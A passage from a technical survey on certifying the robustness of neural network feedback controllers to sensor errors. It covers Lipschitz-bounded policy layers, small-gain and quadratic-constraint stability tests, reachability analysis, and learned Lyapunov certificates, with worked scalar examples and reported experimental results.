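It is tempting to treat a certificate on a policy's actions as a safety guarantee for the plant:

- Under any sensor error up to ε, each action moves by at most some amount η.
- Small changes in the action do little harm.
- Therefore the plant is safe.

The bound η depends only on the network, and the certification methods described above can prove it. Whether small action changes do little harm depends on the plant, so analyzing the network alone cannot settle it. An action error changes the next state, and through the plant's dynamics that change affects later states. If the loop corrects it slowly, each new error adds to what remains of the old ones. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, warn that a robustness guarantee for the controller alone "may not result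 in robust closed-loop performance".

### The better certificate loses the plant

For example, a scalar plant might follow x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with an actuator that can push by at most 1 in either direction. At a deviation of 5, the plant's own growth adds 1 per step, which is the most the actuator can remove. Beyond 5, the deviation grows whatever the controller does.

Policy A applies u = −0.21·(x + d) and policy B applies u = −1.2·(x + d), both cut off at ±1. With a perfect sensor (d = 0), both bring the state to its target from any starting point within 5 of it. Policy B removes a small deviation in one step, while policy A removes only 1 percent of it per step.

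If the sensor is wrong by up to 0.4, policy A's action is off by at most 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. Policy B's can be off by 0.48, nearly six times as much. Anyone comparing the policies by their action certificates would choose policy A.

Suppose the sensor always reads 0.4 too low and the state starts at zero. Under policy A,

x(t+1) = 0.99·x(t) + 0.084.

The state rises slowly and passes 5 after 90 steps. After that, no control action can bring it back, even if the sensor recovers. Under policy B the next state is −1.2·d(t), so its size never exceeds 0.48 for any sequence of errors up to 0.4. The cut-off at ±1 does not change that bound.

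Policy A can tolerate sensor errors up to about 0.238. Slightly above that limit, it fails very slowly. A constant error of 0.24 takes about 480 steps to push the state past 5, so a short test would show only a small, steady drift.

### Discrete actions that provably stay the same

With the discrete-action certificates described earlier, guarantees on individual actions can extend to the whole trajectory. If the chosen action provably stays the same at every step and the plant is deterministic, an attack does not change the trajectory, however the plant would have responded to a different action.

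Requiring that sensor error never change the action is a severe condition for an unstable plant. Suppose a scalar plant can be pushed only by −1, 0 or +1, and the policy pushes toward zero whenever the reading is more than 0.5 from zero. From a start of 0.3 with a perfect sensor, the state runs 0.36, 0.43, 0.52, and then a push sends it to −0.38. At step 9 it is 0.4996. An error of 0.0004 there would trigger a push that the undisturbed policy does not make, so the certificate for a ten-step run covers only smaller errors. The state keeps growing toward the switching points between pushes, so a longer run can only shrink the certified error further.

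Much larger errors do no real harm to this loop. With errors up to 0.1, the policy sometimes pushes a step early or late and the trajectory changes completely, but the state stays within 0.72 of its target, compared with 0.6 with a perfect sensor. This loop can therefore stay safe even when the action changes, whereas policy A's loop was unsafe even though its action barely changed.

### The missing premise

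Let e(t) be the action error, the difference between the action the policy takes on the false reading and the action it would have taken on the true state. While the actuator stays within its limits, the loop is

x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)·x(t) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ η.

Under policy A, 99 percent of an action error's effect remains after one step, 98 percent after two steps, and so on. The effects of a steady error of size 1 add up to 100, so the state can reach 100 × 0.084 = 8.4 if the actuator has no limit. Under policy B, nothing remains after one step, so the total is 1 and the bound is 0.48. At k = 0.2, the edge of instability, the total is infinite, however small η is.

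The argument that certified actions make the loop stable is missing a premise, which is that the effects of action errors die out fast enough in the closed loop to sum to a finite total. With a proof of this, the argument is valid, and the state's distance from its target is at most η times that total. The plant must also stay in the region where the proof holds, which for the limited actuator means within 5.

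For a neural policy, the total is no longer a geometric series, because the loop responds differently in different states. Two kinds of methods can still bound it. One treats the policy as an uncertain component with limited gain, as in the small-gain theorem, and the other computes all the states the loop could reach.

### Gain tests for loops with a neural policy

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, put the action error directly into the loop. Their controller applies u = π(x) + e, where π is the neural policy and e is the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds to its actions. Their certificate proves that

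∫|x|² dt ≤ γ²·∫|e|² dt

over every time span, for a loop that starts at rest. The same inequality covers action errors that come from a sensor. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error d causes an action error of at most L·|d|, so the energy gain from sensor error to state is at most γ·L.

The method needs a plant model made up of a known linear part that is already stable and a remainder whose behaviour the engineer can bound. It also needs upper and lower limits on the policy's slopes, meaning how fast each action changes with each measurement. A computer then searches for an energy function V = x′Px whose rate of change stays below γ|e|² − |x|²/γ for every policy within those limits. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. It doesn't use the network's weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter, and the certificate remains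 valid while training changes the policy, as long as the slopes stay within their limits.

An unstable plant first needs a conventional controller. In the scalar example, a controller with gain 0.7 leaves x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), and the learned policy is added to this loop. The policy takes the place of the model error in the earlier small-gain example. Any slope up to 0.5 in size is safe, and the safe range widens to between −1.5 and 0.5 if the engineer also knows that the policy mostly pushes against the deviation.

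Jin and Lavaei found the same effect on two simulated systems. The first was a formation of four aircraft with 15 state variables, in which each aircraft's policy received only its distance from its neighbours. With a single limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant, they could certify stability up to 0.8. Specifying which measurements each policy does not receive raised this to 1.2, and using one-sided slopes raised it to 2.5. For the second system, the 39-bus New England power grid, the three figures were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1.

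The highest figure in each set is the least well supported. Jin and Lavaei inferred the one-sided slope limits from the policies' behavior during training, which samples only some states, but the theorem requires the limits to hold at every state the certificate covers. The grid analysis also assumes that voltage angles at different generators never differ by more than 60 degrees, and the energy inequality does not by itself show that they stay within that range under a persistent error.

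The slope limits did not hurt performance much. On the formation task, the learned policies had a cost of 41.0, compared with 58.3 for the conventional controller. On the grid, their cost was 23.9, compared with 50.8. Grid policies trained without the limits did slightly better at first, but they began to deteriorate after about 500 training iterations and eventually destabilised the grid.

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses the network's actual weights. A neural network consists of linear operations and simple nonlinear functions called activations, such as tanh. The linear operations can be combined with the linear plant, which leaves only the activations to bound. The method has four steps.

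1. Choose a range for the inputs to the network's first layer, and work out the range this implies for every later activation.
2. Within its range, trap each activation between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, tanh(v) lies between 0.76·v and v. Such a condition is called a quadratic constraint, because it says that the product of two differences is never negative.
3. Search for a function V = x′Px that decreases at every step for any activations that satisfy the constraints.
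4. Check that the states with V ≤ 1 keep the first layer's inputs within the range chosen in step 1. Otherwise the proof would rely on bounds that might stop holding.

The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and the theorem guarantees that the loop returns to its target from anywhere inside it.

A one-neuron policy for the scalar plant, u = −tanh(1.2·x), shows why the range of inputs matters. It is a smooth version of policy B with the actuator limit built in. Over all possible inputs, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v. The lower bound includes a policy that does nothing, so these bounds cannot prove stability. The deviation shrinks whenever tanh(1.2x) is more than a sixth of 1.2x, which holds for deviations up to just under 5. Bounding tanh over a limited range therefore gives a proof for nearly the whole region from which recovery is possible.

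This analysis assumes exact readings. Policy A would also pass a test of this kind, because with a perfect sensor it returns from every start within 5. A proof of stability implies some tolerance of small sensor errors, but Yin and colleagues' theorem does not calculate how much, and policy A tolerates too little. Their second theorem lets the plant differ from its model through delays, unmodelled dynamics and other perturbations of bounded effect. They tested the approach on an inverted pendulum and on the steering dynamics of a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses related constraints to design controllers instead of checking finished ones, and acknowledges that this adds conservatism, the gap between what a certificate can prove and what is true.

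### Reachable sets with noisy sensors

Reachability analysis asks which states the loop could occupy after one step, two steps and so on, starting from a given set. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, include measurement errors with known peak limits. Each step of their calculation goes as follows:

1. Enlarge the current set of states by the largest sensor error to get every reading the policy might receive.
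2. Use CROWN, a tool for bounding neural networks, to find two linear functions of the reading that enclose the policy's action from above and below.
3. Put these functions into the plant equation, together with the worst sensor error and load disturbance, and find the largest and smallest value of each state variable.
4. Take the resulting box as the current set for the next step.

The analysis must link each action to the sensor reading that produced it. A simpler analysis would find the full range of possible actions and assume that any of them could occur in any state, which is close to the reasoning behind the tempting argument. For policy B, with the state within 0.48 of zero and sensor errors up to 0.4, the actions range from −1 to 1. The simpler analysis therefore allows a push of +1 at a state of +0.48, which gives a bound of 1.58 on the next state. After four steps the bound exceeds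 5, although the true state stays within 0.48 of zero.

Everett and colleagues measured this effect on a plant with two states, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons. They compared the area of each computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states. After five steps, the simplest method that treated the network and plant separately gave a set about 650,000 times too large. Their method, which analyses the two together, was off by a factor of about 1,600 and took 0.02 seconds. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced the factor to 35 and took 0.26 seconds. An earlier method based on semidefinite programming was off by a factor of about 200 and took 43 seconds, and its running time grew steeply with the depth of the network.

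The noisy test used a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The sensor error was at most 0.001 in each variable, a millimetre if positions are in metres. The method took 0.11 seconds to bound the quadrotor's state for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. It took about 25 seconds on a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables. Both plants were analysed in linear form, with a fully known model. On a nonlinear oscillator with a cubic term and no noise, the bounds were noticeably looser.

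The horizon is a serious limitation. A 12-step analysis of policy A, started from rest with sensor errors up to 0.4, would show the state staying within 0.96 and no sign of danger, although the plant can be lost at step 90. The analysis can be extended to more steps, but each box is slightly too large and the next one is computed from it, so the excess accumulates.

If the computed set at some later step fits inside an earlier one, the same bounds keep applying and the guarantee holds for all time. Policy B passes this check at once, since states within 0.48 of the target lead only to states within 0.48 of it. For policy A, no set within 5 of the target passes, because a symmetric interval must extend to 8.4 before the next interval fits inside it.

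Working backward from the forbidden region can give tighter answers. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates which states would lead the policy into that region and checks that the starting set contains none of them. In the paper's example, a robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other depending on where it starts. A single forward set has to cover both paths and everything between them, including the obstacle, so the forward analysis reports a possible collision. The backward analysis can show that no starting state leads to one. The paper demonstrates the method on a system with six state variables but assumes exact sensor readings.

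| Method | Plant model it needs | Largest tests | Time covered | Sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lavaei | Stable linear part, bounded remainder | 15-state formation, 39-bus grid | Unlimited | Covered as an action error, measured by energy |
| Yin and colleagues | Linear, with bounded perturbations | Pendulum, vehicle steering | Unlimited | Assumed to be zero |
| Everett and colleagues | Known linear or polynomial model | 6 states with noise, 270-state space station | 12 steps for the noisy quadrotor | Any error up to a stated peak |
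| Rober and colleagues | Known linear or nonlinear model | 6 states | A fixed number of steps | Assumed to be zero |

### Scale in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these tests are tiny by deep learning standards. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability analysis based on network verification is practical only for controllers with up to hundreds of neurons, because the computed sets become very conservative as networks grow. This rules out motion planners with millions of neurons. The paper therefore leaves the large planner unverified and adds a small neural controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. It proves bounds on the tracking error of the small controller alone, which works for plans hundreds of steps long. This division is sensible because the small controller closes the loop with the plant.

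Other work tries to keep the bounds tight for longer. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) bounds one step of the policy and the plant together as a single computation, then repeats this for later steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does something similar for plants that move continuously between control actions. It alternates between bounding the policy's action and following the plant until the next action, using one mathematical form for both so that the link between state and action is preserved at each switch.

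Nonlinear plants remain hard. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to improve performance, and notes that reachability suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", the steep rise in difficulty as state variables are added. The 270-state result from 2021 avoided this because the plant was linear and the sets were simple boxes. *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies branch-and-bound to nonlinear plants, which splits a problem into smaller cases and discards those it can settle. Its definition of safety allows for perturbations but covers a fixed number of time steps, so a slow drift like policy A's could begin during the verified period and end after it.

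Uncertain sensor readings have received less attention than network size. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses them with a method from the same family as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. That equation is hard to solve, which has traditionally restricted such methods to plants with few state variables.

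## Lipschitz-constrained policies and the performance they give up

Verification tools analyze a network after training, and their bounds are loose when the network is steep. An engineer can instead limit the policy's steepness before training starts. A policy with Lipschitz constant L turns a sensor error of size ε into an action error of at most L·ε in every state, including states not visited in training. But the limit also restricts how strongly the policy can respond to real deviations, and some plants need a strong response.

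### Loop gain against the policy's steepness

For a linear policy u = −k·(x + d), the Lipschitz constant is k, and the closed-loop gain from sensor error to state is k/(1 − |a − k|). The table gives this gain for the unstable plant used so far (a = 1.2), one that stays where it is without control (a = 1), and one that recovers by itself (a = 0.8).

| Lipschitz constant k | Gain, a = 1.2 | Gain, a = 1 | Gain, a = 0.8 |
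|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no finite bound | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 21 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Lowering the Lipschitz constant k from 0.7 to 0.2 helps the stable plant but means losing control of the unstable one. It also makes the stable plant more sensitive to load disturbances. In the long run, a load disturbance of at most W moves the plant's state by at most 1.1W at k = 0.7 and by up to 2.5W at k = 0.2.

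No cleverer policy gets around the limit of 0.2 on the unstable plant. Let π be any memoryless policy, neural or not, with Lipschitz constant L, and start the plant from two different states x and y with a perfect sensor. The next states differ by

|1.2·(x − y) + π(x) − π(y)| ≥ (1.2 − L)·|x − y|.

If L is below 0.2, the factor 1.2 − L is greater than 1, so the gap between the two runs grows at every step without limit, and at most one of them can stay bounded. At L = 0.2 the gap need not grow, but it never shrinks, so the two runs cannot both reach the target. Stabilising this plant therefore requires L to be above 0.2.

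A Lipschitz constant above 0.2 is not enough, though, because the constant limits the size of the response but not its direction. The policy u = +0.7·x also has constant 0.7, and it nearly doubles the deviation at each step.

For the stable plant (a = 0.8), a policy with π(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant L below 0.2 guarantees a stable loop. In that case |x(t+1)| ≤ (0.8 + L)·|x(t)| + L·|d(t)|, so the gain is at most L/(0.2 − L). When a = 1.2, the same limit on L guarantees an unstable loop.

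### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies an activation function. The matrix stretches a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, and the common activations never have a slope above 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

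A policy's Lipschitz bound also depends on the units of its sensors and actuators. *TACO* (2025) trains a policy for acrobatic flight and, after each update, scales down any layer whose spectral norm exceeds a limit. Its bound is the product of the layer limits and the factors that rescale the sensor readings and the actions. If those factors are 10 and 2, the bound is 20 even when every layer's limit is 1.

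The product is easy to compute and often far too large. Suppose two neurons both receive a reading y, and the policy outputs the difference of their activations:

u = tanh(y + 1) − tanh(y − 1).

Each term has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of their difference is between −1 and 1. But the weight matrices, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each have spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. For a chain of ten such blocks, this method gives a bound of 1,024, although the true constant is at most 1. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights from a policy never worsens a bound of this type, but acknowledges that the bound "can be loose compared to the true sensitivity of the policy".

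Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Barbara and colleagues note, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large network. The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of activation slopes. If each neuron's activation is either flat or sloped, 64 neurons allow more than 10¹⁹ combinations. In practice, designers choose an upper bound they can compute and build the network to satisfy it. Any looseness in the bound further restricts the policies that training can find.

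### Layers with a built-in bound

The simplest constructions keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix W at or below 1, whatever values the underlying parameters take during training. A scaling factor then sets the Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

- Spectral normalization divides a freely trained matrix by its largest singular value. The other singular values can be much smaller than 1, so signals shrink as they pass through the layers.
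- The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer divides each column by the square root of its total overlap with all the columns, itself included. If the columns are already perpendicular, this gives each one length 1. Training tends to bring the singular values close to 1.
- The Cayley layer starts from a free square matrix P, forms S = P − P′ (the prime marks the transpose), and uses W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. Every singular value of W is then 1. For two inputs and two outputs, W is a rotation.

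All these layers rely on the product bound, so they also exclude some networks that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. For example, spectral normalization would divide each weight matrix of the two-neuron policy by √2. If the policy used an activation whose slope is always 0 or 1 instead of tanh, this would reduce its steepest slope from 1 to 1/2, even though it satisfied the constraint before normalization.

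The Sandwich layer treats the matrices on both sides of an activation σ together:

g(x) = √2·A′·Ψ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹·B·x + b), with A·A′ + B·B′ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that sets each neuron's scale. The layer g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 because the spectral norm of its derivative never exceeds 1. At any point, the derivative is 2·A′·J·B, where J is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes, all between 0 and 1. Replacing B·B′ with I − A·A′ shows that the squared norm is at most the largest value of 4s(1 − s) over the eigenvalues s of A′·J·A. This expression is at most 1, with its maximum at s = 1/2.

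The individual matrices can have norms above 1. The two-neuron policy can be written as a Sandwich layer with B as the column (1, 1)/√2 and A as the column (1, −1)/√2, which gives a certified constant of 1 with no shrinking. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) shows that Sandwich layers can represent every network that satisfies a much tighter bound computed by semidefinite programming. These layers can be trained directly with ordinary gradient methods. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network with 3 million parameters performed about as well as an earlier Lipschitz-bounded design with 118 million.

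Image-based policies need convolutional layers. The original Sandwich design for these layers works only on images whose side length is a power of two, and it treats opposite edges as neighbours. *LipKernel* (2024) removes both restrictions.

### Penalties and learned local bounds

Many robotics groups prefer to discourage steepness during training. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adds the penalty

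E[ ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖² ],

where the gradient is with respect to the state s, and the average covers states and actions from training runs. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian of fixed width σ, this works out to the average squared slope of its mean action divided by σ². Like the training reward, this average puts no limit on the policy in states that training never visited.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, make the limit depend on direction. They set a maximum stiffness, which is how hard the robot pushes back per unit of displacement, and penalise only slopes that would exceed it. This limit is easier to interpret physically than a single number, but the method still enforces it with a penalty. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) reports that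 spectral normalization matched gradient penalties in simulation and on a real humanoid, and used less graphics memory.

Another line of work lets the permitted slope vary with the state. *LipsNet* (Song and colleagues, 2023) builds an adaptive Lipschitz constant into the policy network and can replace an ordinary network in most reinforcement-learning algorithms. Its successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), traces jittery actions to steep policies and noisy readings. It penalises the network's local slopes to reduce the steepness, and adds a trainable filter that suppresses the frequencies where noise dominates. The team also used it to drive a small robot vehicle. *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* puts the filtering inside the neurons, each of which averages out fast changes at a learned rate. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning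 Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalises the gap between the action in a state and the average action over the states that could have followed the previous one.

These methods reduce actuator wear, which is their main purpose. Their value against a worst-case sensor error is less certain. The most harmful error for the scalar loop is a constant offset, and a filter tuned to remove fast noise passes it unchanged. Filtering can also delay the reading, and a one-step delay raised the worst deviation of the scalar loop from 1.4ε to 4.1ε.

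### Lipschitz-bounded policies on a pendulum and in Pong

Barbara and colleagues tested how much performance a policy loses in practice under a hard bound, and whether the type of layer matters. On the pendulum they compared ordinary networks with Sandwich networks of similar size, training ten policies for each bound. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary network, which if anything favours it.

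The ordinary policy earned an average reward of −153 and the policy with bound 4 earned −157, a loss of under 3 percent. With a delay of 0.1 seconds between measurement and action, or an attack of size 0.11 on the readings, only the bounded policy could hold the pendulum upright, with small oscillations under attack. Tightening the bound improved robustness only up to a point, since at bound 3 the policies performed worse. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the optimal swing-up policy, which switches the torque abruptly. A pendulum is also unstable near upright, so its policy probably needs some minimum slope, as the policy for the scalar plant with a = 1.2 does.

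The second task was a full 21-goal game of Pong played from images. For each type of layer, they trained four policies per bound. They then searched for the smallest attack that made a policy lose on average, measuring attack size as the square root of the summed squared pixel errors in each step's input. The table shows some of their results. The "largest slope found" comes from a numerical search, so it is a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant.

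| Policy | Certified bound | Largest slope found | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | −16.9 | not tested |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
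| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

At bound 10, the Sandwich policy loses 0.6 points and withstands attacks at least ten times larger. The spectrally normalized policy loses nearly every point at the same bound. Its slope is barely a quarter of what the bound allows, because the product bound overestimates the network's slope. At bound 100, the two policies are about equally steep, but Sandwich still scores higher and resists attacks twice as large, so the looseness of the product bound doesn't explain the whole difference. At bounds of 20 and above, Cayley layers resist larger attacks than Sandwich layers, so the advantage of Sandwich over Cayley is confined to tight bounds. The good result for spectral normalization on the humanoid is consistent with these findings if its limit there was loose enough for the task.

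The guarantees in these experiments cover only the network's output. For the pendulum policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4, a sensor error of 0.11 can change the output by at most 0.44, but no limit on the pendulum's angle is calculated from this. In Pong, an attack cannot change the policy's move if that move's score exceeds every other move's by more than √2 times the Lipschitz bound times the size of the attack. Barbara and colleagues measured the outcome of games and did not compute these margins. Their Pong attack maximises the change in the network's output at each step, so an attacker trained to plan over the whole game could lower the figure of 200.

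### From the policy's constant to a bound on the state

Al Makdah and colleagues supply the missing calculation for policies that imitate an expert controller. Their method fits a policy to recorded states and actions under the constraint that its Lipschitz constant is at most L. Suppose the expert's loop keeps at most a fraction q of a deviation at each step, one unit of action moves the next state by at most m, and the imitator's action differs from the expert's by at most e anywhere within distance r of the target. If

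m·(L·ε + e) ≤ (1 − q)·r,

then a state that starts within r of the target stays there, and in the long run its distance from the target is at most m·(L·ε + e)/(1 − q). The argument is the one used for the scalar loop, with the sensor error and the imitation error added together.

For the unstable scalar plant with the expert gain 0.7, q is 0.5 and m is 1. An exact copy of the expert has L = 0.7 and e = 0, which gives 1.4ε, as before. With a limit of L = 0.3, the imitator under-reacts. Its closest match to the expert is u = −0.3·x, which misses the expert's action by up to 0.4r and tolerates sensor errors up to r/3. At L = 0.21 the tolerated error falls to 0.048r. With r = 5 that is 0.238, the largest error that the sluggish policy with the limited actuator could tolerate. At L = 0.2 the imitator tolerates no sensor error. Lowering L therefore reduces the term L·ε in the condition, but raises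 e once L falls below the expert's own constant.

In the paper, q comes from bounds on the expert's cost and can be more pessimistic than the true rate. The learning error e is known only with some probability because the number of demonstrations is finite. Two policies with Lipschitz constants L and L* that agree at a recorded state can differ by up to (L + L*)·δ at a distance δ from it. A tight Lipschitz limit therefore also makes the imitator more predictable between demonstrations.

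Al Makdah and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated vehicle with four state variables, whose expert policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With L = 1, the imitator reproduced the expert exactly. With L = 0.1, it followed the planned path poorly, but sensor errors of up to 0.5 barely changed its performance, while visibly degrading the expert's. The extra cost caused by sensor errors rose steadily until L reached 0.51, then stayed constant. They found the same pattern with a simulated wheeled robot.

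Without control, the vehicle coasts at constant speed instead of running away, much like the case in the middle column of the first table. On a plant that runs away, a low Lipschitz limit would have reduced the imitator's robustness as well as its accuracy. The theorem would not apply there, because the imitation error would be too large to satisfy its condition.

### A reward certificate for cloned policies

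Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, also imitate an expert but certify the total reward. For a policy that picks one definite action per reading, their bound on the loss caused by sensor errors of size ε is

(1/(1 − ρ))·(L_r + ρ·R·L_P/(1 − ρ))·L·ε.

ρ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward per step, L_r is the rate at which the reward changes with state and action, and L_P is the rate at which the probabilities of the next state change. L comes from the product of the layer norms.

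The bound has two weaknesses. First, L_P is infinite for a plant without randomness, because two slightly different actions usually lead to two different next states, and the probability of reaching either one jumps between 0 and 1. Second, the bound is loose. In CartPole, where the policy chooses at random between two pushes, it extends the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 and is just as loose. With a network limit of 10, an error of 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 20,000, although the largest possible loss is 100.

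The experiments are more encouraging. Wu, Jin and colleagues learned a separate norm for each layer and penalised the product of the norms only when it exceeded a chosen limit. The table compares clones trained with and without the limit, for errors of up to 0.03 on the robots and 0.1 on CartPole. "Worst" is the lowest of the average rewards under three types of error.

| Task | Limit on the product | Ordinary clone, no error | Limited clone, no error | Ordinary clone, worst | Limited clone, worst |
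|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The Lipschitz limit lowers the reward by at most about 2 percent when there are no sensor errors. It raises the worst score by half on Humanoid and by much less on CartPole and Hopper. On Hopper, the gain is smaller than the spread between episodes. The limits in the table were well chosen, and smaller limits also lowered the reward when there were no sensor errors.

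### Spectral normalization with a stability proof

A Lipschitz limit can also guarantee stability directly, through the small-gain theorem. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) fixes the spectral norm of each layer so that the product of these norms and the plant's gain stays below 1. The loop is then stable whatever weights training produces. The theorem does not apply in this form to the scalar plant or the linearised inverted pendulum, because both are unstable without control.

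The second plant Takase and colleagues tested is a linear model of the pitching motion of a NASA research aircraft. Its gain is 30.8, so the policy's Lipschitz bound must be below 1/30.8, or about 0.032, to guarantee stability. They set the norm of each of the policy's three layers to 0.31, for a product of 0.030. An ordinary policy trained on the same task had layer norms with a product of about 217. The constrained policy was stable by construction but performed inadequately, because it had too little control authority to change the aircraft's naturally stable motion much.

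They therefore relaxed the method by normalising only the hidden layers during training and leaving the output layer free. They then checked the finished network with the stability test of Yin and colleagues. On the aircraft, this policy performed almost as well as an ordinarily trained one. The test also certified recovery from a larger set of starting states than it did for the ordinary policy, because small hidden weights keep the input to each activation function in a range where straight lines bound the function tightly.

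On the pendulum, halving the norm of each of the two hidden layers from 1 to 0.5 enlarged the certified region, but training took longer to reach the same performance. The output layer's norm grew from 1.9 to 6.8 to compensate, so the product of all three norms hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 1.7. The policy kept the slope that the pendulum needs and became easier to prove stable. The stability test assumes exact sensor readings.

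### Separating the stabilising slope from the network

Newer designs don't count that slope toward the network's Lipschitz limit. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), the action is K·y + V·η + d, where y is the reading, K an ordinary gain matrix, d a constant, and η the output of a network whose neurons feed back into one another until their values settle. All the matrices are trained together. Separate certificates then check the finished controller's stability and performance on a linear plant, in discrete or continuous time.

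A loop transformation achieves a similar separation inside an existing network. If an activation's slope lies between 0.76 and 1, the transformation treats it as a fixed slope of 0.88 plus or minus an unknown amount of up to 0.12. The fixed part joins the linear equations, and only the unknown part counts as uncertainty. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses this transformation to design a neural controller and its Lyapunov function for a reaction–diffusion plant, such as a rod that generates heat along its length and can be controlled only at its end. The calculation uses a version of the plant with a finite number of variables. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) applies the same transformation to make the Lipschitz constraint convex, which makes training and certification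 easier to combine.

*Neural-ESO* (2026) stabilises the plant with a conventional controller and an observer, which estimates disturbances from the sensor readings, and uses a network with Lipschitz constant L to add a learned estimate. The proof requires the controller and the observer each to damp errors faster than the connection between them feeds errors back. If they do, the combined error eventually enters a bounded region and stays there. A smaller L reduces the damping that both need, even when the plant is unstable, because stabilising the plant does not depend on the network's slope.

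## Learned Lyapunov and barrier certificates when the state is mismeasured

A Lipschitz limit on the policy bounds the plant's state only if the closed loop also shrinks deviations. For a nonlinear plant, the usual proof of this is a Lyapunov function V, which decreases at every step but is difficult to find by hand. Since 2019, researchers have trained a neural network to serve as V while training the policy. Most of the resulting certificates assume exact sensor readings, so an engineer has to work out separately how a faulty sensor affects them.

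### Training a policy and its Lyapunov function together

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced the approach in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas, to find states where V failed to fall. The method had trouble with plants of more than two state variables. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the solver during training with a search that takes less computation. This newer method requires the plant's equations and has four steps.

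1. Choose a box of states around the target. Build V so that it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights.
2. Give each state a violation score, V(x(t+1)) − (1 − α)·V(x(t)), where α is the fraction by which V should fall per step. A positive score counts as a violation, and so does a next state outside the box. States where V is above a level c don't count, because the certificate will not cover them.
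3. Start from many random states and move each one in the direction that increases its violation. Add these counterexamples to the training data, adjust the policy and V to remove the violations, and repeat. Another term in the loss pulls chosen states below the level c, which enlarges the region.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run the verifier α,β-CROWN. It computes a guaranteed bound on the violation over the whole box and splits the box into smaller pieces wherever the bound is too loose.

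If the verifier proves the condition on every piece, the plant returns to its target from every state in the box where V is below c. The search in step 3 can't prove this, since it may have missed a violation.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box. On a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues could always find a counterexample to that requirement. Training succeeded once they ignored states where V exceeded c.

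The same recipe works for a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in states that the plant must never enter. In place of a falling V, the condition is

h(x(t+1)) ≥ q·h(x(t)), with q between 0 and 1.

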